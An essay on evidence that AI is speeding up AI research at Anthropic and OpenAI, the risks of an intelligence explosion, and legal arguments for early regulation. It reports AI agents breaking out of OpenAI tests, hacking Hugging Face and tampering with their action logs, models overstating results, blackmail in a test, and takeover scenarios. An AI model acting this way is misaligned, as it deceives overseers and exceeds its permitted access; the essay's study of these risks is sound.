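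People also still supplied most of the ideas. According to iXBT, OpenAI's safety researchers and those who refine its models after initial training said people came up with all the main ideas behind its two latest models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Researchers who work on initial training had developed some ideas with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said it had suggested important ones. Another thought they were still better than the agents at judging which ideas deserved attention, but was not at all sure this would last.

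If agents were already speeding up the whole of research, OpenAI's models should be improving faster, and they are, but only slightly. iXBT reports that the leading models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with Epoch's own estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's recent pace is about 17 per cent faster, though some of the difference may come from the two versions of the index.

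### METR's study of Anthropic

In its public risk report for August, Anthropic judged the speed-up from AI to be significant but less than twofold. It had become less confident in that judgment because its most concrete tests had begun to "saturate" (Benzinga, 2026), meaning that models scored too high for the tests to measure further improvement.

The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for "dramatic" acceleration. According to Ajeya Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the company crosses this threshold when its models improve at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, provided that automation is a plausible cause. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study.

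*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of the August report gave a central estimate of the speedup just below two, and that the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR read the private version and calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

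Anthropic had reasons to report either a high or a low figure. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may like to hear that a company is speeding up, but a figure above two would have crossed its own safety threshold. Any bias in the August report was towards the lower figure.

On 5 November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based on about fifteen interviews and internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Most of the METR staff involved concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

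The public evidence that AI has sped up AI research comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. METR compared how fast scores rose before and after October 2025 and found that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included every developer's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

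METR's figure also depends on models that Anthropic has not released. Anthropic had reported a figure of 1.7 shortly before, but that left out the newest of these models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on the study, accepts that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace had barely changed. Outsiders who track only released models may therefore miss an acceleration.

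METR acknowledged two reasons why its figure might be too high. The index measures tasks whose answers are easy to check, which are the tasks AI improves at fastest, and Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Naam thinks that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its rivals by copying what they already knew. The estimate could also be too low, because some growth rates inside Anthropic had risen further in recent months.

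Sceptics had expected less than METR found. Ryan Greenblatt wrote in April, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, that AI was very unlikely to be making the company's staff work as if they were four times faster. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected an overall speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

### How much of the gain is due to AI?

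METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training had not caused the acceleration, though it thought that factors other than AI had contributed substantially in late 2025.

Cotra estimated how much faster researchers would have to work for overall progress to double. A model's ability depends on the computing power used to train it and on how efficiently its software uses that power. If each normally contributes half of the progress, and training power keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. Software progress needs both researchers and computing power for their experiments. If the two matter equally and only the researchers speed up, they must work nine times as fast to triple software progress, because the square root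 of nine is three. Allowing for ideas getting harder to find, Cotra arrived at roughly ten times. That is close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff reported, but the polls are such weak evidence that the match may be a coincidence.

The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that only the researchers sped up. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more chips for experiments. He uses a formula in which labour counts for slightly more than computing power (exponents of 0.55 and 0.45). Under this formula, tripling software progress requires either a more than sevenfold gain in labour alone or a threefold gain in both labour and computing power for experiments. Once he allows for such an increase in computing power, AI's share of the acceleration falls below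 half.

The economists Garicano and Imas also found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, but they did not determine how much of it came from AI. Part of the dispute is about whether to count indirect effects. If Anthropic bought more chips because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI is still an indirect cause. But a company cannot triple its chips every time its models improve, so an acceleration that needs ever more chips will slow down when money or supply runs short.

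Outsiders can't settle the matter, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, said that the evidence was commercially sensitive and might give competitors a "roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That is a serious reason, since publishing a way to go faster would worsen the danger METR was studying. But it leaves everyone else having to trust METR on the 80 per cent figure, and METR accepted that the public had to rely on its judgment more than was ideal. METR's staff and Anthropic's researchers were also very unsure how to fit the evidence together.

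### Tests of invention

A company's overall pace does not show whether its AI could do the research alone. Two experiments tested this more directly, and the AI systems fell well short in both.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI, the research group behind the capabilities index, asked AI models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed and the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their scores are poor evidence that they could have invented it.

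Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), gave agents the central question of each of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the original authors graded the results and rejected both of the agents' papers. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* explains that such tests are needed because most benchmarks of AI research use narrow tasks with easily verified results, and good scores on them can make full automation seem closer than it is.

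Two papers and one training method are a small sample, and stronger models have appeared since, but the results fit the other evidence. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, with some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger part. OpenAI's researchers also described AI as good at engineering but weak in judgment.

### Weak and strong recursion

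Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but was writing in a personal capacity, argued in *Iron Makes Iron* that the public debate confuses two kinds of self-improvement. In weak recursion, a technology is an important input to making more and better versions of itself. Ironworkers used iron tools to make iron, and railways carried the materials for more railways. In strong recursion, a technology can plan and carry out the development of its successor by itself. As far as anyone knows, this has never happened.

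Ball saw ample evidence of weak recursion but almost none of strong recursion in the figures from Anthropic and OpenAI. METR had measured progress on well-specified tasks, and he suspected that people usually did the specifying. OpenAI's September report supports him, since high-level planning made up only a tiny fraction of its agents' output. He added that METR had ruled out only the computing power used for training. Engineering, experiment design and data generation use a different supply of computing power, which every leading company has expanded enormously.

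Ball wants laws that keep people in control of AI development, and he supports outside evaluators inside the companies. But he opposes a ban on using AI to improve AI, which he thinks would also hamper safety work. His employer would be among the first companies such a ban affected, but his distinction between requiring human control and banning the practice is still sound, and it would help people drafting a measure like the one Casar wants.

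The distinction is less reassuring about speed, because Ball himself expects that weak recursion could make AI's abilities rise faster over the coming year than they ever have. The argument for regulation depends on a fast leap in those abilities, not on AI working alone. The two kinds of recursion also blend into each other, because researchers who give AI a week's work at a time specify much less of it than those who give it an hour's.

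### Naam's case that no explosion is near

Ramez Naam, who had estimated that the loop needed to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, later compared forecasts with what happens inside companies. Many forecasts extrapolate a METR chart of the length of tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they would take a person. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* points out that the chart is based on benchmark tasks with clear right answers.

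He found that AI could handle tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with a success rate of 80 per cent. He had already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for vague instructions and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmarks were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

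The 16-minute figure depends heavily on the choice of an 80 per cent success rate. The same company's agents succeed nearly half the time on tasks of two to four hours. Which figure matters depends on how much work a failure causes. If a computer can easily check the result, an agent that succeeds half the time can try again, but if a person has to find the mistake, it may be quicker not to use the agent at all.

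Naam presents good evidence against forecasts of superintelligence within a year or so. His evidence is less reassuring about the long term, as he partly concedes, because even a 100-fold gap is only about seven doublings. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubled every four months, AI would close the gap in a little over two years. His case therefore depends on the slower growth he found in OpenAI's data, which covers only a few months.

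### What would show that the loop is closing

Cotra's reasoning suggests a test of whether AI progress is reinforcing itself. As easy improvements run out, AI has to help researchers more and more just to keep progress at twice its old rate. If each new model instead raises the rate further, to three times the old rate and beyond, while staff and chips grow no faster than before, then AI progress is reinforcing itself. If the rate settles at about twice the old one while models keep improving, that would mean ideas are getting harder to find about as fast as AI gets better at finding them.

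Outsiders could apply this test only if companies published how much computing power they use for experiments and running agents, as well as for training. If the pace fell back when chip purchases slowed, that would support Tadepalli's view. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck over the next twelve months, in computing power or anything else, but it was not confident and had changed its view several times during the study.

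Repeating Epoch's experiment would test whether AI can invent research methods. If new models, without human steering, regularly matched or beat human methods that they could not have seen in training, AI would be close to improving itself without human help. If their scores stayed low while their coding kept improving, people would still limit the pace of research. In OpenAI's figures, signs that AI was getting close would be agents that choose which research to pursue and long tasks that succeed without human intervention.

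A measure that does not depend on easily checked tasks would also help. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts unfamiliar text before its developers refine it further. But perplexity can miss progress. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's scores hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, even though its models improved greatly by other means. The scores have since improved sharply.

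These signs would all take time to appear. Even with a year of scores, including those of unreleased models, METR could only narrow its estimate to between 1.5 and 2.8. Even people with access to the company's data could miss a rise from twofold to threefold for months.

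## Would a sudden leap in AI be dangerous?

A sudden leap in AI would probably be dangerous, mainly because it would leave people less time to deal with threats that steady progress also brings. Speed could also bring great benefits, as Chalmers noted, so anyone defending the second premise of the argument for regulation must explain how a leap would lead to grave and irreversible harm.

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) say that such an explosion is possible but not certain, and that it could bring medical cures forward by years or decades. The 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, but also Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, whose companies are trying to automate AI research. They also describe four ways an explosion could do great harm. People could misuse AI before defences are ready,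 or lose control of it. One state, company or faction could gain a decisive lead over everyone else, and states could fight because they fear a rival is about to gain one.

### Misuse that outruns defences

The danger of misuse depends on whether AI speeds up defenders as much as attackers. Chan and colleagues think it might in computer security, where AI that finds flaws can also help repair them, though organizations still have to install the repairs. Defense is harder in biology. Even if AI helps equally with designing viruses and vaccines, a virus copies itself and spreads unaided, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, ship it and give it to each patient.

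Developers can give defenders a head start. Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not release them generally until June. In April, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Claude Mythos* that anyone with access could have found unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser, though he was relying on the company's claims. Anthropic gave selected partners early access so they could fix such flaws. In a reply that Mowshowitz reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Dario Amodei wrote that the delay probably used up much of the company's lead of several months.

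A company with the most capable model can use its lead to repair the world's software only until a rival matches it. If all the leading companies advanced ten times as fast, a lead that lasts four months today would last about twelve days, leaving very little time for those repairs.

Safeguards also fail for ordinary reasons. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced filters to stop its models from helping people build biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company left them off in its contractors' chats for eleven months. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had blocked possible attempts to misuse its models for such weapons. So misuse can happen without a singularity if AI improves faster than the defences against it, and a leap would widen that gap.

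### How people could lose control

The argument about loss of control has three steps, the first of which is that developers cannot reliably choose an AI system's goals. Paul Christiano, who helped to invent a standard method of training models on people's judgements of their answers, set out the reasoning in the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. He leads the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but he spoke only for himself. Training rewards high scores, he argued, so it produces models that seek high scores and will cheat or lie to get them. When developers penalize cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. Christiano called the available fixes promising but partial. According to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*, he thinks even the method he helped to invent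 will probably break down at some point.

As AI takes over more of the research, people will see less of it. Anthropic estimated that by August AI was completing 26 per cent of the company's research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent in March. Chan and colleagues argue that people who no longer do the work lose both the chance to notice faults and the expertise to recognize them. People could ask other AI systems to check the work, but nobody yet knows how to make such checks reliable. A system with the wrong goals might also corrupt the development of its successors.

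Finally, people might not be able to correct the mistake afterwards, as a carmaker can by recalling a faulty car. In an interview discussed in Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano doubted that AI companies would notice the trouble in time. Even if they noticed and stopped, thieves might steal the dangerous model or the techniques behind it, and someone less careful would carry on. Chan and colleagues add that a capable system might keep running on computers outside its developer's reach.

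None of these steps requires a singularity. Training could produce the wrong goals at any speed, and people could hand over their research gradually. But a leap would shorten the time between the first sign of trouble and the arrival of a system that nobody could stop.

### Christiano's odds

Christiano began his lectures by saying there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He defined a takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals and deciding what happens on Earth, with a president as unable to stop them as one person would be to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die. He put the chance at roughly 50% if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He hoped the real figure was much lower, but thought the risk would stay exceptionally high even with realistic government action. He said any such number is a subjective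 opinion, because nobody has a model or comparable events from which to calculate one.

His estimate of the risk has risen quickly. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that in September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 per cent within a year and 15 per cent within three. In the November interview he said that the risk over the next year was closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent, and well above 10 per cent if developers went ahead at full speed. In between, he had changed his view of how fast AI would advance because of AI's results in mathematics and computer science and METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

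Christiano also saw about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down. If nearly all the danger comes from superintelligence, his figures imply that a hastily built one would escape control more than 30 per cent of the time. A critic who accepted that, but thought superintelligence had only a 3 per cent chance of arriving within a year, would put the risk for that year at about 1 per cent. Much of the disagreement about Christiano's near-term odds is therefore about premise 1, the speed of progress. His longer-term worry depends less on that premise.

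The 25 leading researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) disagreed about the risks, the timing and whether an intelligence explosion is possible at all. Infobae cites Gizmodo's remark that some AI safety organizations raise money and benefit from a sense of urgency, though Gizmodo thought it cynical to consider only that. Christiano, however, does not oversell his own organization, putting its chance of success closer to 10 per cent than to 50.

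### From misbehaviour to takeover

In July 2026 OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents cybersecurity tests that each was supposed to attempt alone. Chan and colleagues recount that the agents coordinated, reached the internet without permission, broke into Hugging Face to get private information and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. METR investigated in August and found that about 700 of them took part in the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored. They also took over the OpenAI computers that were running the test.

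Christiano thinks this episode followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would. He says it differed mainly in that the agents did not come to see people as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. Those are large differences, since without these motives the episode amounts to very elaborate cheating in an exam. But he argues that much more capable agents might find complete control the surest way to protect a good score. Mowshowitz largely agrees with him but suspects that many people doubt this claim, and he lists ways such an episode could end better. The agents might get their score and lose interest, they might hold back because of the consequences, or people might notice before the damage became irreversible.

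It is also hard to say how common such behaviour is. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts that found only four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems. In all four, the instructions wrongly described the setting as a simulation without internet access. But Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 test runs by Britain's AI Security Institute. In most of the 481 million transcripts, the model probably had neither a reason nor an opportunity to break into anything. The British testers set a hacking task, left internet access on and used a version with its cyber safeguards switched off. Their result is a better guide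 to what happens when people give capable agents hard tasks and few restraints, but a poor guide to ordinary use.

Contrived tests can overstate or understate how dangerous a model is. Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026) describes an experiment set in a fictional company, where Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail an executive in 96 of 100 runs. The researchers had deliberately left it few alternatives. Several later models never did so in the same test, but Anthropic warned that they might have already known about the test. Exame also describes a real incident in which a smaller Claude model, asked to demonstrate how to use web pages, sent the police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. The tip was classified as spam.

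In *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (The Korea Times, 2026), the economist Daron Acemoglu sees no compelling evidence that models will escape human control if developers train and monitor them better. He thinks companies optimize models for crude measures, such as test scores and user approval, and so produce a "distorted intelligence" that cheats and becomes more likely to break down as people demand more of it. He compares it to a car with a fine engine and no working steering or brakes. He recommends simpler measures and AI built for narrow tasks.

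Acemoglu and Christiano largely agree about the cause, but disagree about whether better training would fix it and about what happens to a badly trained system as it gets more powerful. If Acemoglu is right that such systems become brittle, they may never manage the long chain of actions that a takeover requires. They would also make poor AI researchers, which would weaken Good's loop. But his comparison to a car without brakes gives little reason to think a leap would be safe, because such a car is more dangerous with a stronger engine.

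The most useful evidence on present danger concerns Anthropic's August risk report, which raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) also gave low risk as their best guess. They relied mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light, since they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing.

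The limited ability of today's models is a good reason for calm, but a sudden leap would remove that limit. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one of its limitations that models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as developers scale them up. In a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

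### One actor far ahead

A decisive lead in AI would be dangerous even if the AI did exactly what its owners asked. Chan and colleagues argue that checks on power, between countries and within governments and companies, depend on nobody being far better than everyone else at making and carrying out plans. Learning to control AI would not restore those checks, and might strengthen whoever had escaped them.

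By one rough estimate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers if AI reached expert level. The company can generate about 10 trillion tokens (small chunks of text) a day, and an AI agent produces about 500,000 tokens when it attempts research that would take a person a day. Allowing for error, the estimate ranges from 2 million to 200 million researchers. It assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's models, which may be optimistic.

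A leap could also turn a small lead into a large one. Suppose a company four months ahead of its rival starts improving its AI ten times as fast, and the rival speeds up equally when it reaches the same level four months later. By then the leader would have made progress that would take forty months at today's pace. Without the speedup, the rival would stay only four months behind, so a decisive lead between roughly matched competitors probably requires something close to an intelligence explosion.

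Fast progress and secrecy could be enough for a leader who wants to dominate only one country. People with secret access to the best systems could use them to sway or threaten key officials. A government that had automated its main functions would need the cooperation of fewer people to seize or hold power.

Leaks, theft and imitation would reduce the danger of one developer's lead by spreading the technology, but they would also give it to more people who might misuse it or lose control of it. Keeping models secret would limit that spread but help the leading developer stay ahead.

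### Conflict over the prospect of a lead

States could go to war over the prospect of a sudden leap in AI, even if the leap never happens. Chan and colleagues warn that a government has a reason to threaten or strike first if it believes a rival will soon be able to disarm or dominate it. The government may have to guess whether that is true, because much of the relevant evidence is inside companies.

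This is the only route to danger that requires neither a singularity nor especially fast progress, because governments only have to expect a singularity. That is awkward for people who make the singularity argument in public, since a minister persuaded that superintelligence will settle the balance of power has a stronger reason both to negotiate and to attack. In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for an AI race based on much the same belief, though it did not call for force.

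### What intelligence cannot speed up

Chan and colleagues give several reasons why a leap might have less effect than they fear. AI could become superhuman at mathematics and hacking long before it was superhuman at everything, which would give people time to respond. Even a generally superhuman system would have to wait for experiments to finish and for suppliers to make specialized materials, and it might have to comply with regulations. AI might also speed up safety research, and in some fields it could help defenders more than attackers.

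These limits matter more for some dangers than for others. Christiano expects a takeover might use hacking, politics and persuasion, drones and robots, and new weapons. Robots and weapons need factories, so physical limits would slow them unless AI took over equipment that people had already built. Hacking and persuasion mostly need computers and an audience, so these limits would slow them less. A biological attack would need a laboratory, but defending against one would take factories and clinics for millions of people.

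Institutions would slow AI down only as long as they chose to. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports Christiano's point that people and nations would also run risks by not using powerful AI while others did. A ministry that requires human approval for every decision may drop that rule when its rivals do. Where a law is what slows AI down, the slowdown cannot be used as an argument against having laws.

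The objection about limits is most convincing against the idea that an AI could remake the world within days, but it gives little reason to doubt the harm that computers can do to other computers.

### What Chan and colleagues recommend

They ask governments to prepare three sets of measures and to put them into effect as evidence appears:

1. To see what is happening, governments should consider requiring companies to report how far they have automated their research, how fast their AI is improving and how they oversee it. They could also place independent auditors inside companies, as American nuclear regulators station inspectors at power plants.
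2. To steer or restrain an explosion, they should consider making further development conditional on safety measures, testing powerful research systems on isolated networks and preparing to pause particular work in data centres. Between states, they should share reports of incidents, run war games, make clear what they would try to deter, and negotiate agreements on dangerous uses and ways of checking compliance.
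3. To adapt, they should write emergency plans, fund medical defences against biological attack, make sure that governments' own AI obeys the law, and give citizens tools to detect and contest abuses.

GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary from the research centre where Chan works, is blunter and lists "a speed limit on capabilities growth" among its examples. Neither version calls for an immediate halt. Christiano goes further and thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security and governance to stop later if necessary.

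Much of the list would be useful even without an intelligence explosion. Medical defences would help against any epidemic, and incident reports would have helped in July. The speed limit, however, would help only if fast progress is itself dangerous, and it would also delay the cures. Chan and colleagues acknowledge the drawbacks of delay. They also warn that a badly designed law could let a government slow every company except a favourite, giving that company the kind of lead the law was meant to prevent.

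## Why make rules before it happens?

Governments need to make rules before a leap in AI only if they could not finish making them once it had started. The third premise of the argument for regulation is that they could not. Whether that is true depends on how long a leap would last and how long governments take to make law. Nobody knows how long a leap would last, but the record of past treaties suggests that waiting would fail if the leap lasted a year or two, and might work if it lasted ten years or more.

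### How long rules take

| Agreement or law | Work began | In force | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | August 1965 (first American draft) | March 1970 | about 4½ years |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1980 (working group in Geneva) | April 1997 | about 17 years |
| EU AI Act | April 2021 (Commission's proposal) | August 2024 | 3 years 3 months |
| Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident | April 1986 (Chernobyl accident) | October 1986 | 6 months |

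Other starting points would give longer times. In 1958, Ireland first asked the United Nations to act against the spread of nuclear weapons, about twelve years before the non-proliferation treaty took effect. Even a treaty in force may lack important members or take decades to carry out. France and China did not join the non-proliferation treaty until 1992, and the United States destroyed the last of its declared chemical weapons in 2023.

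Governments moved much faster after Chernobyl, but they agreed only to tell one another about nuclear accidents. They could also start from guidelines on the subject that experts at the International Atomic Energy Agency had written the year before.

National governments can act faster still. In early 2020 many of them closed borders and businesses within weeks, using emergency powers they already had. A government could probably order a data centre to shut down in a day, so some response might still be possible after a leap began. But officials would have to know which systems to stop, and their order would not apply to laboratories abroad.

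Suppose a treaty takes five years. If the leap takes one year and governments start negotiating on the day it begins, the treaty arrives four years after the leap ends. If the leap takes fifteen years, they have ten years left to apply the treaty, and they can learn from the early years as they write it. In practice they would start late, because a leap is hard to recognize, as METR's wide range of estimates for Anthropic showed.

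People therefore disagree about premise 3 largely because they disagree about premise 1. Those persuaded by the Forethought researchers' forecast have little reason to wait, while those who expect a lack of people and chips to keep slowing research have more.

When a leap might start matters too. Suppose a leap has a 10 per cent chance of starting each year. If governments begin work today on a treaty that takes five years, there is a 41 per cent chance that the leap starts before they finish. If they wait five years before beginning, the chance rises to 65 per cent. In this example, beginning early helps but does not guarantee safety.

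### A duty to act under uncertainty

Some lawyers think that governments are not free to wait. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. All three are law professors at the Chinese University of Hong Kong. Their reasoning has five steps:

1. The risk is not zero. In a 2022 survey, more than a third of researchers on language processing thought that AI could cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war.
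2. The harm would be irreversible. Climate change allows some trial and error, but people might have only one chance to keep control of a superintelligence.
3. The precautionary principle, which forbids states to use scientific uncertainty as a reason for delay, is a general principle of international law and covers more than the environment.
4. The right to life obliges states to protect people from foreseeable threats, including those that private companies create and those that cross borders.
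5. Precaution is part of that obligation when a threat to life is grave but uncertain, so states must regulate the development of AI.

The argument does not depend on an intelligence explosion. Druzin and colleagues call one the "nightmare scenario" and accept that diminishing returns might prevent it, but say nobody can prudently rule it out. The survey only weakly supports the argument's first step because it records opinions from before ChatGPT. The agents that broke out of OpenAI's tests in July 2026 are better evidence that AI can escape its makers' restrictions, but they are not evidence of a threat to humanity.

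The best legal support for making rules early concerns dangers that had not yet killed anyone. The European Court of Human Rights has held that states must protect people who live near hazardous sites such as reservoirs and waste tips. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, wrote in 2019 that a state can violate the right to life even if the threat never results in a death. In 2022 it considered a complaint from Torres Strait Islanders about rising seas that might threaten their lives in 10 to 15 years. It did not find that Australia had violated their right to life, so the case shows only that the committee will hear such a claim.

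### Where the legal argument is weak

The most doubtful step in the argument is the claim that precaution is a general principle of international law. In 1998 the World Trade Organization's appeal judges wrote that, at least outside environmental law, the principle "still awaits authoritative formulation". In 2006 a WTO panel found that no international court had authoritatively recognized it as a general principle. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea told states in 2024 that they must apply precaution to greenhouse gases, but that opinion was about ocean pollution.

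Druzin and colleagues reply that states have also written precaution into agreements on chemicals, biotechnology and food safety, and that the purpose of precaution was always to protect human life. This makes it reasonable to extend the principle to AI, but does not show that states have agreed to do so.

Lawyers also disagree about whether the precautionary principle requires action or only permits it. The WTO's judges took the permissive view in a dispute over asbestos, ruling that a government may rely in good faith on a respected minority of scientists. A country that restricted dangerous AI could cite that ruling if a trading partner complained, but the ruling does not require any government to act.

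Requiring developers to prove that their systems are safe would need still more legal support. In 2010 the International Court of Justice said that taking a precautionary approach to a treaty did not reverse the burden of proof. Druzin and colleagues think a reversal would be logical because developers hold most of the information about the danger, but they concede that it lacks enough international support.

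The right to life also has limits as an argument for early rules. When someone complains that the police failed to protect a particular person, the European Court of Human Rights asks whether the authorities knew, or should have known, of "a real and immediate risk". The Human Rights Committee endorsed precaution only for environmental harm, and its comments do not bind states. China has signed the treaty that the committee monitors but has never ratified it. Druzin and colleagues respond that the right to life also binds states as customary international law, but customary law is even less clear about what a government must do about AI.

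Governments therefore have good legal grounds for acting early, but any duty to do so is untested. Even if the duty were firm, they could choose how to meet it, and Druzin and colleagues do not say what the rules should contain. Their argument may be most useful to campaigners, who could take it to human rights tribunals as climate campaigners have done.

### Precaution against rules

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the precautionary principle, taken literally, forbids everything, because both regulating and not regulating carry risks. If AI would bring a cancer treatment forward by ten years, people would also die because of a rule that delayed the treatment. The law professor John McGinnis applies this reasoning to AI. He considers the benefits certain and the existential risk disputed, so he would postpone any rules against that risk until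 regulators know more.

Druzin and colleagues point out that Sunstein made an exception, the "Anti-Catastrophe Principle", for cases where people face a possible catastrophe and cannot assign a probability to it, as long as regulators choose the least costly measures that work. This is a fair reply to critics who leave out the exception when they quote Sunstein. But the exception gives less guidance when both choices might lead to catastrophe. A person who expects AI to stop the next pandemic could cite it against a long pause. Sunstein's condition about cost also favours testing and reporting over a ban, unless there is reason to think that testing would fail.

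Another objection is that a tiny probability of a vast harm could be used to justify almost anything. A one-in-a-billion chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight expected deaths. If we also count ten million billion people who might live in the future, the same chance amounts to ten million expected deaths, which would justify almost any restriction. The same arithmetic would also justify rushing to build superintelligence, if that had a one-in-a-billion chance of saving humanity from an asteroid.

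Supporters of regulation can avoid this trap by not relying on tiny probabilities. Premise 1 requires a chance too large to ignore, and Christiano's estimates, whatever their merits, are in whole percentages. The law sets a similar threshold. In 2011 judges at the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea said that precaution applies where there are "plausible indications of potential risks". An invented threat would fail that test. Druzin and colleagues sometimes write as if any risk above zero were enough, which is much harder to defend.

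### Rules for the wrong technology

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can easily change it but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, it is so much a part of the economy that changing it is slow and expensive.

The EU's AI Act shows that rules can come late and still become outdated. Legislators added rules for general-purpose models only after ChatGPT appeared, and the threshold they chose, based on the computing power used in training, is already becoming outdated. Developers have since found that they can also improve a model by letting it use more computing power when it answers, so training computing power is a poorer guide to what a model can do.

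Lawmakers can limit the damage by making rules easy to revise. The Commission can change the EU's computing threshold without a new law. Treaties are harder to amend because each party must usually consent, but they could follow the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lists controlled chemicals in an annex that members can change through a simpler procedure. In 2019 they added the Novichok nerve agents, about twenty months after attackers used one in the English city of Salisbury. That was quick for a treaty but would still be too slow for a one-year leap in AI.

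It is usually easier to repeal a bad rule than to reverse a loss of control over AI, which is a reason to err on the side of caution. However, companies and officials adapt to rules and then defend them, so a bad one can last for decades.

### Resilience instead of restriction

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most developed case against early restrictions in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025). They reject the picture of AI as an impending superintelligence, though they do not claim it is harmless. They compare its likely effects to those of the Industrial Revolution, and expect people to stay in control while the technology spreads slowly through the economy.

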